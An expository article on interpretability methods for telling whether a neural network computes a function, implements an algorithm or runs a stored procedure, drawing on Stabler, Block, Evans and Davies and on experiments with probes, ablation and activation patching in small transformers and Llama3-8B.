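# How to Tell Whether a Neural Network Computes a Function, Implements an Algorithm or Runs a Stored Procedure

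## Three claims about how a network does a task

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a set of examples, but nobody specifies the steps it should take to reach them. The people who train a network to add, translate or play chess therefore know what it does but often have little idea how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining and altering the insides of trained networks. They may claim that a network computes a certain function, that it implements a certain algorithm, or that it retrieves a stored procedure and carries it out. These claims differ considerably in strength, and correct answers alone support only the first, which is the weakest. It is easy to move from one claim to another without noticing.

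Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours. The numbers run from 0 to 58, and any sum of 59 or more has 59 subtracted from it, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Suppose three machines answer all of them correctly.

Three machines add numbers modulo 59 in different ways. The first is a table with 3,481 cells. Given 40 and 30, it goes to row 40, column 30, and prints the 11 stored there. The second is an adder. It computes 70, checks whether 70 is at least 59, subtracts 59 and prints 11. The third stores a list of instructions in memory (add the two numbers; if the result is 59 or more, subtract 59; print what is left), and a general mechanism fetches and executes each one in turn. If someone changes each 59 in the list to 61, the same mechanism adds modulo 61 and prints 9.

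### Function, algorithm, stored procedure

A function pairs inputs with outputs but does not specify how to get from one to the other. All three machines compute the same function. An algorithm is a set of steps, with intermediate values, that computes a function. The adder implements one, and its intermediate value on this question is 70. Many algorithms can compute the same function. A counting machine could start at 40 and step forward 30 times, going from 58 back to 0 on the way, and it would also stop at 11 without forming 70. Trained networks can use other methods for this task that treat the numbers as positions on a circle.

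Strictly speaking, looking up a cell is also a procedure, with a single step. A lookup table differs from other procedures in that it stores a separate answer for each input and the entries share nothing. The cell for 40 + 30 could be wrong while every other cell was right. The adder cannot make such an isolated mistake, because it uses the same subtraction for thousands of questions.

Many systems fall between the table and the adder. One example is a bag of heuristics, which combines many partial rules, each covering some of the inputs, to produce the answer. One rule might be that when both numbers are below 30, the answer is at least as large as either of them. No single rule like this determines the answer, but enough of them together can. Unlike a table, the system applies the same rules to different inputs, but it doesn't follow the same chain of steps for every input.

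A stored procedure is held in a state separate from the machinery that carries it out. There are two kinds. In a selected routine, the steps are built into the machinery and the separate state only switches them on. For example, pressing the multiplication key on a pocket calculator starts the multiplying circuit, but the key press contains no information about how to multiply. Some activation patterns in language models, called function vectors, seem to act in a similar way. In an interpreted program, the separate state encodes the individual steps and general machinery reads them one by one, as with the strip of memory. An engineer can change a step of an interpreted program by rewriting a line of the strip, but changing a step of a selected routine requires changing the machinery.

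A network that runs a stored procedure goes through its steps, so it also implements an algorithm, and any network that implements an algorithm computes a function. The reverse implications do not hold. Evidence that a network runs a stored procedure is therefore also evidence that it implements an algorithm. But a perfect score on all 3,481 questions does not distinguish between the table, the adder and the instruction reader.

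### Stabler's three levels

The distinction comes from an argument about human grammar. Noam Chomsky and other linguists had suggested that a speaker's mind contains a representation of a transformational grammar, a system of rules relating the forms of sentences to underlying structures, and that this representation governs how the speaker uses language. The philosopher Edward Stabler wanted to know what it would take for any physical system to contain a program that governs it. He set out three "grades of program involvement" in his doctoral thesis, *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology* (1981), and applied the computational perspective to the linguists' claim in *How are grammars represented?* (1983).

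At the first level, a theorist picks a way of reading a system's physical states as symbols. The system computes the function if it reliably moves from the state that stands for a question to the state that stands for the right answer. The theorist may write out a program at this level too, but only as a convenient way to specify a complicated function. At the second level, the system also passes through states that match each step of the program, in the right order, and the program must have more than one step. At the third level, the system also contains a representation of each instruction, and a control mechanism ensures that the right instruction takes effect at the right moment. Each transition happens because of the instruction then in effect.

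These definitions have a loophole, which Stabler points out. The function that a program computes has the form d ∘ M ∘ e, where an encoding e turns the question into machine states, the program M transforms those states, and a decoding d turns the result into an answer. The definitions allow d to do the whole computation. For example, the machine could leave the pair (40, 30) unchanged, and the decoding could map that pair to 11. With a suitable decoding, a program that does nothing "computes" addition modulo 59, or any other function. Stabler accepts this result and replies that computational descriptions are interesting only where the program itself makes complicated changes. That reply is reasonable for a theory of computing machines, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever chooses the decoding.

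The third level, running a stored procedure, is harder to establish than it may look. Stabler describes a circuit for adding two whole numbers in which one electronic box adds one to x, another subtracts one from y, and a test box releases the result when y reaches zero. An engineer has wired the boxes together in the order of the flowchart. The circuit implements an algorithm, including its loop, but contains no representation of that algorithm. Stabler argues that a hardwired system can compute any program that a program-using system can. It follows that neither the outputs nor a complete list of the intermediate values can show that a system is following stored instructions. Stabler's more extreme example is Mars, whose travel away from the Sun can be read as a computation of Newton's law of gravitation, though nobody thinks Mars is following stored instructions.

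For Stabler, whether an internal state counts as a program depends on the mechanism by which it governs the system, not on how much it governs. The numbers 2 and 3 steer the adding circuit, since other numbers would make it behave differently, but they are only data. The thesis groups selected routines, in which an encoded program cues a ready-made routine, with the step-by-step execution of an encoded program, and makes little of the difference. But its own definition requires each instruction to have a representation that takes effect at its own step. A cue that starts a ready-made routine does not provide this, so only an interpreted program fully reaches the third level.

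The neuroscientist David Marr separated what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that does the work. Stabler's first two levels correspond roughly to Marr's upper two. Stabler's third has no counterpart in Marr's scheme, because it concerns how a system carries out its algorithm but doesn't include details of neurons or transistors. Morton's *On levels* (1983), a published commentary on Stabler's paper, noted that Marr and Tomaso Poggio had already made the central point in 1976, that a higher-level description never determines a particular lower-level one.

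Morton also qualified the nesting: a theory of the algorithm is automatically a theory of the function only if it is complete. Morton observed that most psychologists start with the algorithm of some component, assuming that the mind divides into modules, and an account of one module does not determine the function of the whole. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position when they explain one component of a network.

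Another commentary, printed beside Morton's, illustrates the two extremes with video game machines. A Pac-Man arcade machine can play only that game unless someone alters its circuits, while a home console plays whatever cartridge its owner puts in. The commentator thought human grammar was most like the console, with fixed hardware that permits many programs, though not all.

### The dispute with Berwick and Weinberg

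Stabler concluded that linguists had a weak case for the view that a grammar governs language processing as a program governs a programmed machine. They drew their evidence from explanations of how people understand sentences, the formal properties of grammatical rules, and explanations of how children acquire language. Stabler argued that none of these supports the view.

In the same year, Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, asked in what sense a model of sentence processing may "realize" a grammar. Stabler criticised their answer in *Berwick and Weinberg on linguistics and computational psychology* (1984), and they replied in *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar* (1985). The exchange was partly about whether a grammar is a first-level theory at all, meaning one that specifies which inputs go with which outputs without claiming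 a shared algorithm. Berwick and Weinberg conceded that a grammar does not exactly describe people even at this level. People make sense of ungrammatical sentences and have trouble with grammatical ones, so the grammar and the human parser (the mental process that works out a sentence's structure) do not match inputs to outputs in exactly the same way. They also said that their 1983 article had described a range of possible relations between the two, from a close match of rules to mere agreement in input and output, and had offered no evidence for choosing among them.

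Berwick and Weinberg gave two kinds of reason for a closer relation between grammar and parser. In a 1984 book they had argued that for one constraint, which limits how far a phrase can move within a sentence, the parser must mirror the form that the grammar uses. They also argued that a theory in which one store of knowledge serves for parsing, speaking and learning is more economical, and therefore better, than a theory with several unconnected stores, and that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wants the extra stores. Stabler had objected that linguists choose grammars for their simplicity, and that there is no evidence that the mind's representations are as succinct as possible. Berwick and Weinberg answered that simplicity matters because simple systems are easier to learn, and learnability is a psychological matter.

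Their answer is somewhat persuasive at the level of the algorithm, because what a learner can acquire narrows down what it is likely to have acquired. It is much weaker at the third level, since a child might acquire a hardwired parser as readily as a readable set of rules. The preference for a single store is, as Berwick and Weinberg said, a working hypothesis. In *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, Pereplyotchik (2011) later defended a modified version of the claim that speakers represent syntactic rules, drawing on behavioural and neurophysiological evidence that people build mental representations of a sentence's syntactic properties. Taken alone, that evidence seems to be about intermediate values, which a parser with no stored rules would also have.

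Researchers routinely swap one partly built structure for another inside a neural network and observe the output, an experiment that the people who argued over grammars could not run on human speakers.

### Block's lookup machine

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of behaviour would settle which mechanism produces it, even if we counted everything a system would do in situations that never arise. Block rejected the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and defended psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

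The argument rests on an imaginary machine. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team lists every one in which at least one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out how a particular person might reply. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After the interrogator answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

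Block concedes that the argument doesn't show quite what the paper promised, since a machine that talks sensibly need not match any real person response for response. To fix this, Block lets the programmers consult a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha. Block also estimates that an hour's conversation would require roughly 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replies that the argument needs only a logically possible machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated that such a machine could physically sustain a conversation for only about 27 seconds, even if it stored a bit in the smallest volume that physics recognises. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius would manage less than six seconds. A complete table is therefore not feasible for open conversation, but one for addition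 modulo 59 would fit on a few sheets of paper, so a table is a serious possibility for that task.

McDermott (2013) raises a different kind of objection in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Nobody has to write the table by hand. Someone could start with a computational model of a mind and apply automatic program transformations, of the kind used to speed up software, until only a table remained. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original model with mental states should also credit the optimised version, so the table cannot be dismissed as unintelligent out of hand.

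McDermott's objection is a serious problem for Block's conclusion about intelligence, but it does little to weaken the point that matters for judging networks, which is that two programs can behave the same and work differently. The objection itself depends on that being possible. A table derived automatically from an adder still answers 40 + 30 by looking up a cell, and one can still corrupt that cell without affecting the others.

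### Looking inside a network

A network for addition modulo 59 turns each input number into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, then applies a simple operation. The network then outputs 59 scores, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is its result. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, the numbers the layers produce, vary with the input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, many layers also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another, for instance from the first number to the place where the answer must appear.

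A table or an adder would have to be in the weights. A stored procedure could be in the weights or in the context, which is the text a language model takes as input. Some activations would have to carry the procedure's influence.

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a value off the activations. If a probe can recover the running total 70 from a middle layer, that layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. Stabler's thesis discusses an example from biology. A locust's nervous system carries an accurate code for wing position, but when experimenters blocked this signal and substituted random input, the insect kept its flying rhythm. They needed an intervention, a deliberate change to the inside of a working system, to find that the code apparently did nothing for flight.

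The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part of the network, or fixing it at its average value, to see what fails. Without the subtraction, the adder would still get the 1,770 questions whose sum is below 59 right, but it would get the other 1,711 wrong. Clearing one cell of the table would affect exactly one answer.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more specific. Researchers run a network on one question while giving some of its activations the values they take on another question. To predict the result, they write the proposed algorithm as a causal model, a diagram of variables with rules that set each variable from others. On 40 + 30, for example, the counting machine stands at 50 after ten steps, with twenty to go. On 54 + 12, it stands at 5 after ten steps. If that 5 replaces the 50 in the first run, the remaining twenty steps lead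 to 25. Neither run gives 25 when left alone (the answers are 11 and 7), so 25 would be expected from a network that counts but not from one that uses a table. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such exchanges after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts.

To run this test on a network, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The test has the same loophole as Stabler's definitions, because a sufficiently powerful map could do the addition itself.

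Editing goes furthest. A researcher changes a stored answer, a weight or an encoded instruction and checks whether behaviour changes as the claim implies. Real networks rarely behave as neatly as the imaginary machines, because they spread one job over many parts and use one part for many jobs. In clean cases the claims come apart like this:

| Claim about the network | Remove a part | Exchange activations between two runs | Edit |
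|---|---|---|---|
| It computes the function | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| It uses a lookup table | Single answers fail; the others survive | No intermediate value to exchange, so no systematic new answers | A changed entry alters one answer |
| It implements an algorithm | Every question that needs the missing step fails | The output is what the algorithm gives with the exchanged value | A changed step alters all the answers that depend on it, in a predictable way |
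| It runs a selected routine | Without the selecting state the task stops, though the routine remains intact | The whole task switches | A changed state can start another routine, but cannot rewrite a step inside one |
| It runs an interpreted program | Without one instruction that step drops out; without the reader every program stops | An exchanged instruction changes its own step and leaves the others in place | Rewritten instructions produce a new procedure on the same machinery |

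## What outputs alone can settle

A network that looks up sums in a stored table and one that calculates them can both score perfectly on an addition test. But researchers often also know how big a network is and which examples it saw in training. They can use these facts and well-chosen questions to rule out some explanations before looking at any activations. Such tests take little enough effort to run first, and they may be the only ones available to outsiders who study a company's model without access to its weights.

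### Counting the entries

A lookup table for sums modulo 59 has 3,481 cells, each holding one of 59 answers. Each answer takes log₂ 59 ≈ 5.9 bits, so the whole table takes about 20,500 bits. The size of network needed to store the table depends on how much a network can store per parameter (any number that training adjusts, usually a weight).

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how much small transformers can store by training them on questions with random answers. Random answers follow no rule, so a network can only get them right by storing them. If there are V possible answers and the network gives the right one probability p, it counts as storing log₂ V + log₂ p bits for that question. This is zero if the network spreads probability evenly over the answers, and rises to log₂ V if it is certain of the right one. These networks stored at most about 0.785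 bits per parameter, so a table for sums modulo 59 would need about 26,000 parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher figure for language models, 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, at which the table would need fewer than 6,000. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so a network for this task could easily contain a complete table.

A network with a trillion parameters could not store the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers. There are about 10<sup>40</sup> pairs, and each sum takes about 67 bits. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the table would need roughly 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> parameters, more than 10<sup>29</sup> times as many as the network has. If such a network reliably adds 20-digit numbers picked at random, it cannot be looking up the sums. The numbers need to be random because a modest table of common sums might do well on the questions people usually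 ask.

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, proved that for some sets of N questions, the number of parameters a transformer needs grows roughly in proportion to N, even if it can write out intermediate steps. Addition needs far fewer parameters than these worst cases. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out pairs. The smallest trained entry has 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand has 10. Even at 64 bits per parameter, 62 parameters could store the answers to just over a hundred of the 10<sup>20</sup> possible sums. The parameter counts slightly understate what is built into the entries, because the rules do not count fixed position codes and count shared weights only once, and the designers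 chose both with addition in mind. But neither the position codes nor the weight sharing could hold the missing answers.

A counting argument rules out only a table with an entry for each whole question. A network could still store the 200 results of adding two digits with or without a carry, and use them column by column. That would be an algorithm containing a small table, much like the method children learn at school.

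The fact that a network has room to store a table of answers doesn't show that it uses one. Song and Ye trained networks on half of all the divisions modulo a prime number and tested them on the other half. For the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which would fill a network of about 55,000 parameters. Networks slightly smaller than this got nearly all the questions in both halves right. Somewhat larger networks had room to store the training answers but still learned the unseen answers without delay. Only networks well above 55,000 parameters learned the training answers first and the unseen ones later, a delay called grokking.

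Song and Ye attribute this to larger networks memorising faster. The delay appears at roughly the size where networks begin to fit random answers faster than they learn to divide. The predicted size is consistently somewhat off, but they also expected from this explanation that no network would show the delay reliably for large enough primes. For the primes 197 and 199, no size they tried showed it in all ten runs.

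### Withholding a rule

The usual next step is to test the network on questions left out of training. A table of training answers doesn't contain the answers to these, but the network might still interpolate between similar questions. For example, it could answer 40 + 30 modulo 59 by picking a value between the answers to 39 + 30 and 41 + 30, which are 10 and 12. Language models are harder to test this way because hardly anyone can check whether the training text contained something similar.

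In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) built a task in which predicting from similar patterns gives the wrong answer. A small transformer sees a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This rule, known as XOR, has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray withheld one entry by ignoring the network's prediction during training wherever that pattern occurred, so the network was never trained directly on the correct output for it.

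Suppose the withheld pattern is 101, which should give 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1, so a method that relies on the closest patterns will answer 1. Including more distant patterns doesn't help. If patterns that differ in one, two or three cells get the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the net vote for the right answer is −3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃, which can't be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones. Gray proved similar results for decision trees and for kernel methods, which weight stored examples by a smooth measure of similarity. In the experiments, all of these methods scored 0% on the withheld entry.

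The network could learn the entry for the withheld pattern only from its effect on later cells. Gray trained it to predict four steps in a row, with each prediction serving as the input for the next, so a wrong entry led to later errors that training corrects. A separate calculation confirmed that two steps contain enough information to determine the missing values.

After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the entry, which Gray defined as at least 70% accuracy on the withheld cells. Six of the eight patterns had no successes. Gray trained new networks on those six for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Another rule, which depends on five cells, was easier. With 8 of its 32 entries withheld, all ten runs succeeded and the average accuracy was 96.7%, although Gray has no proof that resemblance must fail for this rule. In a control where the network predicted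 only one step, accuracy fell to 63.1%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer, which indicates that the success depended on the indirect evidence.

It is therefore possible for a transformer to find an answer that nobody gave it and that similar cases would get wrong.

But the result does not rule out a lookup table in the network. The table would have only eight entries, and training may have filled in the last one from its consequences. Gray's proof that a single transformer layer can carry out any rule of this kind uses eight internal units, one for each pattern, which amounts to a lookup table. Gray claims only that the trained networks compute XOR, not that they use a particular circuit to do it.

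A second experiment used operations on whole numbers. The network receives five numbers from 0 to 63, called a, b, c, d and u. Applying one unnamed operation to a and b, then a second to the result and c, gives d. The network must identify both operations and use them in a short calculation that ends with u. Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs, and Gray trained networks with one pair left out. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the missing pair for the four cases Gray studied most closely.

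| Pair left out | Transformer | Nearest neighbour | Kernel regression | Learned tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2 | 0 | 13.8 | 100 |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 99.2 |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 99.8 |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 99.8 |

Over all 49 pairs, the transformer averaged 41.8% and kernel regression 4.3%, so resemblance is again a poor explanation. The learned-tables method (last column) estimates a table for each operation from the training examples, then tries every pair of operations until one fits. It does much better than the transformer, so the experiment can't rule out that the network does a rough version of the same thing, with a table for each part.

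Gray also replaced inputs with random numbers. Replacing a or b changed the network's choice of first operation 62 to 74% of the time, and replacing c or d changed its choice of second operation 69 to 79% of the time. Replacing u, which contains no information about either operation, changed the choices at most 3% of the time. When Gray instead replaced inputs with values that fitted a different operation, the network chose the new operation in 77 to 100% of cases. These tests make it unlikely that the network relies on irrelevant clues. We can learn little from them about what it does with the relevant numbers, because any correct method, including learned tables, would depend on the same inputs.

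### Comparing rival strategies

Outputs are more informative when researchers write down several possible strategies in advance and look for inputs for which those strategies would produce different outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. In in-context learning, a network picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. The researchers drew a set of ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences generated from these chains.

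They compared the transformer with four ideal predictors. Two generalise, using only the current sequence. Suppose that state A makes up 20 of the first 100 states, that the current state is B, and that A followed nine of the ten earlier occurrences of B. A predictor that counts single states gives A a probability of (20 + 1)/(100 + 10), or 19%. One that counts transitions gives it (9 + 1)/(10 + 10), or 50%. (The added 1 and 10 keep the estimates moderate when there is little data.) The other two memorise. They store all the training chains, infer which one probably produced the sequence, and use its transition probabilities. One identifies the chain from counts of single states and the other from counts of transitions. If both identify a chain in which A follows B 80% of the time, both give A a probability of 80%.

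Sequences from new chains distinguish the two approaches. A memorising predictor must treat a new chain as one of its training chains, so it predicts badly, while the predictor that counts transitions adapts. Gibson and colleagues measured how far the transformer's predictions were from each ideal predictor's, weighting sequences from training chains and new chains equally.

Early in training, the transformer was closest to the predictor that generalises from single states, almost regardless of the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then began to memorise, at first identifying chains from single states and then gradually from transitions. With more chains, it switched abruptly to generalising from transitions, but up to about 7,000 chains it went over to memorising after enough further training. Above that number, it seems to go on generalising indefinitely. The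 upper threshold is an extrapolation from how long the change to memorising took with fewer chains, and another method gave a figure nearer 5,000.

Near the lower threshold, transformers trained on the same chains from different random starting weights learned different strategies. A finding that a network "generalises" may therefore hold for only one run at one stage of training.

The comparison also depends on which predictors are included. The closest of the four may still not describe what the network does, and some are hard to tell apart. With many chains, the two predictors based on single states both give nearly equal probabilities to all ten states, so the transformer resembled both. The predictors described as "memorising" store chains rather than answers, so they can handle sequences they have never seen.

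### Errors and long inputs

Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers, because a faulty step in an algorithm causes a pattern of errors across many answers, unlike a faulty cell in a lookup table. *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a demonstration of a small addition network, groups unseen sums by their longest chain of carries. The network learns to handle single carries first, then chains of two, and so on, as expected if it were learning to pass carries from column to column.

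Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, took this approach much further with a calculation that contains two loops. It starts with an odd number n and repeatedly replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves that until the result is odd again. For example, 53 becomes 80, then 40, 20, 10 and 5, so the first loop runs once and the second four times. They trained 56 transformers to predict the last number directly from the first, for starting numbers up to 10<sup>12</sup>. Each used a different base for its numbers, from 2 to 57.

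Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in base 24, but many scores clustered around a few values, such as 55% and 71%. This happened because the networks learned inputs with the same loop lengths together. A quarter of all odd numbers need each loop to run once, and the base-3 network got these right and almost nothing else. Another eighth need the first loop to run twice and the second once. The base-11 network had learned these too, and scored 37%. During training, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% on one combination of loop lengths after another.

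The wrong answers also had a pattern. In base 27, three quarters of them were the right answer multiplied by a power of two, because the network had done too few halvings. After a single run of the first loop, it could do at most three halvings, so we would expect it to answer 10 for 53 instead of 5. Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90% of failures the networks did the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths.

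This is good evidence against both a table and vague resemblance. Charton and Narayanan also call it a full account of the algorithms the networks learned, which seems too strong. A network could make the same mistakes by using a separate formula for each combination of loop lengths, without repeating any step. The networks learned the combinations one at a time, which fits that possibility rather well. Each extra repetition also halves the number of training examples, so the networks may simply have had too few examples of long loops to learn them. But changing the mix of training examples did not produce the large improvement that Charton had found in earlier work on greatest common divisors.

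Measuring how accuracy changes with input length is a similar test. If a network repeats a step that works 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it should get about 90% of ten-step questions right (0.99<sup>10</sup>) and about 67% of forty-step questions (0.99<sup>40</sup>). A smooth decline like this suggests a repeated step, provided that training covered all the lengths equally well. A sudden drop just beyond the longest training examples suggests that the network has trouble with unfamiliar lengths, a common weakness of transformers that *Arithmetic Transformers* (2025) describes as the length generalization problem.

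### What no output can show

Outputs alone can't distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, such as the adder and the counting machine. In Papailiopoulos's contest, for example, some entries with hand-set weights line up the digits of the two numbers and detect carries, while another weights each digit by its power of ten, and all of them score 100%.

Gibson and colleagues ran into the same problem. When their transformer generalised from transitions, it searched the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what had followed. They also built a simpler network that averaged information about all the neighbouring pairs into a single vector and predicted from that. This network could not search the sequence as the transformer did, but with enough training chains and a large enough vector, its predictions came close to those of the same ideal predictor.

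A large enough table can match any algorithm's answers on a finite set of questions, as Block's lookup machine does for conversation. Yu and colleagues proved that for every finite set of questions with one-symbol answers, some transformer with position codes answers them all correctly. They call this memorisation regardless of how the transformer does it, so their theorem is about which functions a transformer can compute, not whether it uses a table.

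Success on new inputs is still evidence against a table. A table copied from the training examples would have no entries for those inputs, so it could give correct answers only by chance. The chance of guessing 20 unseen sums modulo 59 correctly is (1/59)<sup>20</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>36</sup>. The network could contain a complete table, but training must then have produced the missing entries somehow, as it may have done in Gray's experiment.

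Correct answers to new sums do not favour one algorithm over another, since every correct algorithm would produce them. A collection of heuristics, like those researchers have found in language models, can also answer many new questions. Even a network trained to interpret programs may give the correct output for an unfamiliar program without reading its instructions one by one.

Failure on long inputs is only weak evidence against an algorithm. A table of 10-digit sums would fail on 11-digit numbers, but so would a pocket calculator with a 10-digit display, even though the calculator uses an algorithm. In a transformer, longer numbers put digits in positions that didn't occur in training. Charton and Narayanan note that transformers need position codes designed for the problem before they can handle numbers longer than those in training. If a new position code fixes the failure, the arithmetic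 itself probably wasn't the cause.

Some failure on very long inputs may be unavoidable. Yu and colleagues studied transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo a prime. They proved that, for expressions up to any chosen length, some transformer can always score the right answer above the runner-up by a fixed margin. No transformer can do this for expressions of unlimited length, however small the margin, even with perfectly precise weights and written intermediate steps. The proof covers simplified transformers, but even one of these that follows a correct algorithm will eventually make a mistake or fall short of the margin as expressions get longer.

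## Removing parts to tell stored answers from shared rules

Two systems that give the same answers may fail in different ways when a part breaks. The philosopher Gareth Evans used this idea in 1981 to ask what speakers tacitly know about a language, meaning what they rely on but cannot put into words. Evans imagined a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. Sentences with the name *a* are about John, those with *b* are about Harry, those with the predicate *F* mean that someone is bald, and so on.

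One speaker might understand a language of 100 sentences by knowing 100 separate facts, one per sentence, while another might know 20 general facts, one per word. Both understand every sentence, so we can't tell them apart by asking what sentences mean. According to the philosophy blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), Evans proposed looking at how speakers gain and lose the ability to understand sentences, and Martin Davies and others developed the proposal.

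### Loss, learning and revision

Suppose an injury destroys one item of knowledge. The speaker with 100 separate facts stops understanding only one sentence. The speaker with 20 general facts stops understanding ten, such as all those about John. If the injury destroys the facts about both *a* (John) and *F* (bald), this speaker loses 19 sentences rather than 20, because "John is bald" belongs to both groups.

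Someone who learns general facts needs to be taught only 19 well-chosen sentences, while someone who learns sentence by sentence needs all 100. The 19 could be the ten about John and the ten about baldness, which share one sentence and together include every name and every predicate. If *F* turns out to mean grey-haired rather than bald, the speaker with general facts can correct all ten sentences that use it by changing one fact, while the speaker with separate facts has to correct each of them.

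Davies used revision to distinguish two theories that are much more alike. In one, each of the ten predicate facts also covers how to combine that predicate with a name, so 20 facts are enough. In the other, the predicate facts give only meanings, and a 21st fact covers how to combine any predicate with any name. Under both theories, a speaker who loses a name or a predicate loses the same ten sentences. But suppose people start using these sentences about the past, so that "John is bald" comes to mean that John was bald. A speaker with the separate combining rule can adjust with one change, which alters the meaning of all 100 sentences. A speaker without it has to change the ten predicate facts one at a time.

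Davies also described a memory that would mislead anyone who looked only at which sentences are lost together. It stores 100 separate facts, one per sentence, in a ten-by-ten grid of cells. Each cell needs two nutrients to survive, one flowing along its row and the other along its column. If John's row is blocked, the speaker loses all ten sentences about him, just as if a general fact about John had been lost, although no two cells share any information. Revising a cell shows that the facts are stored separately, because the correction changes only one sentence.

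Revision may have its own counterexamples. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the possibility that a similar trick could make separate facts change together. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes someone who predicts how other people's hearts will respond to exercise by experimenting on a spare heart. If the spare heart's muscle became less resilient, a group of predictions would change together, as though the person had revised one axiom of a theory. Heal concludes that, by Davies's definition, this person has a tacit theory of hearts.

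If removing one part of a network changes several answers together, that is evidence that the answers depend on a shared working part, as they do in Stabler's hardwired adding circuit. This supports the claim that the network implements an algorithm. It is not evidence of a stored procedure, because a hardwired part can produce the answers without containing instructions.

### From speakers to networks

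To run this test, researchers first find the parts of the network that matter for a task. They use a proposed mechanism to predict which questions the network should get wrong together without a certain part. Then they ablate that part and compare the network's answers to those questions with its answers to others it should still get right. They need to make the prediction first because almost any damage makes the network get some group of questions wrong, and someone who has already seen the failures can usually find a description that fits them.

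The questions that an ablation shouldn't affect must be about as hard as the others. If removing a part affects sums above 100 more than sums below 100, the network may have assigned lower probability to its answers for the larger sums to begin with. Removing the same number of other, equally active parts is also a useful comparison. The evidence is stronger if removing a different part affects the smaller sums more, because difficulty can't explain both results.

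A lookup table inside a network could behave like Davies's memory. To find the cell for 40 + 30 modulo 59, the network has to recognise the 40. If the part that recognises it fails, all 59 sums that start with 40 fail, even if the network stores a separate answer for each. Failures are more informative when the failed sums don't all share an input. The 1,711 sums that need 59 subtracted include every number except 0 in both the first and second positions. If exactly these sums fail, a shared subtraction step is a much better explanation than a damaged row in a table.

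### Arithmetic in Llama3-8B

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied this approach to four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave it short prompts using each of the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that mattered, they replaced one component's activation with its value on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the answers to the two prompts changed.

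A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign. Most of the remaining computation happens in MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately and consist of thousands of units called neurons. At the last position, a probe could read the correct answer only from layer 16 onwards.

Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. To check that they had found the right one, Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything outside it at its average and measured the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. They put the result on a scale called faithfulness:

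F = (score with the circuit − score with everything fixed) / (score of the intact model − score with everything fixed)

The circuit averaged 0.96, where 1 would mean that it does as well as the whole model. This figure compares scores on prompts that the intact model answers correctly, so it isn't the percentage of questions the circuit got right. The circuit also includes all the MLP layers, so the figure mainly shows that most attention heads are unnecessary. A more informative result is that about 200 neurons in each middle and late MLP layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers.

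Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the question, and many also raise the scores of particular answers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when the result has a certain digit in a certain place, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics and argue that the model gets the right answer by adding up many small increases in its score.

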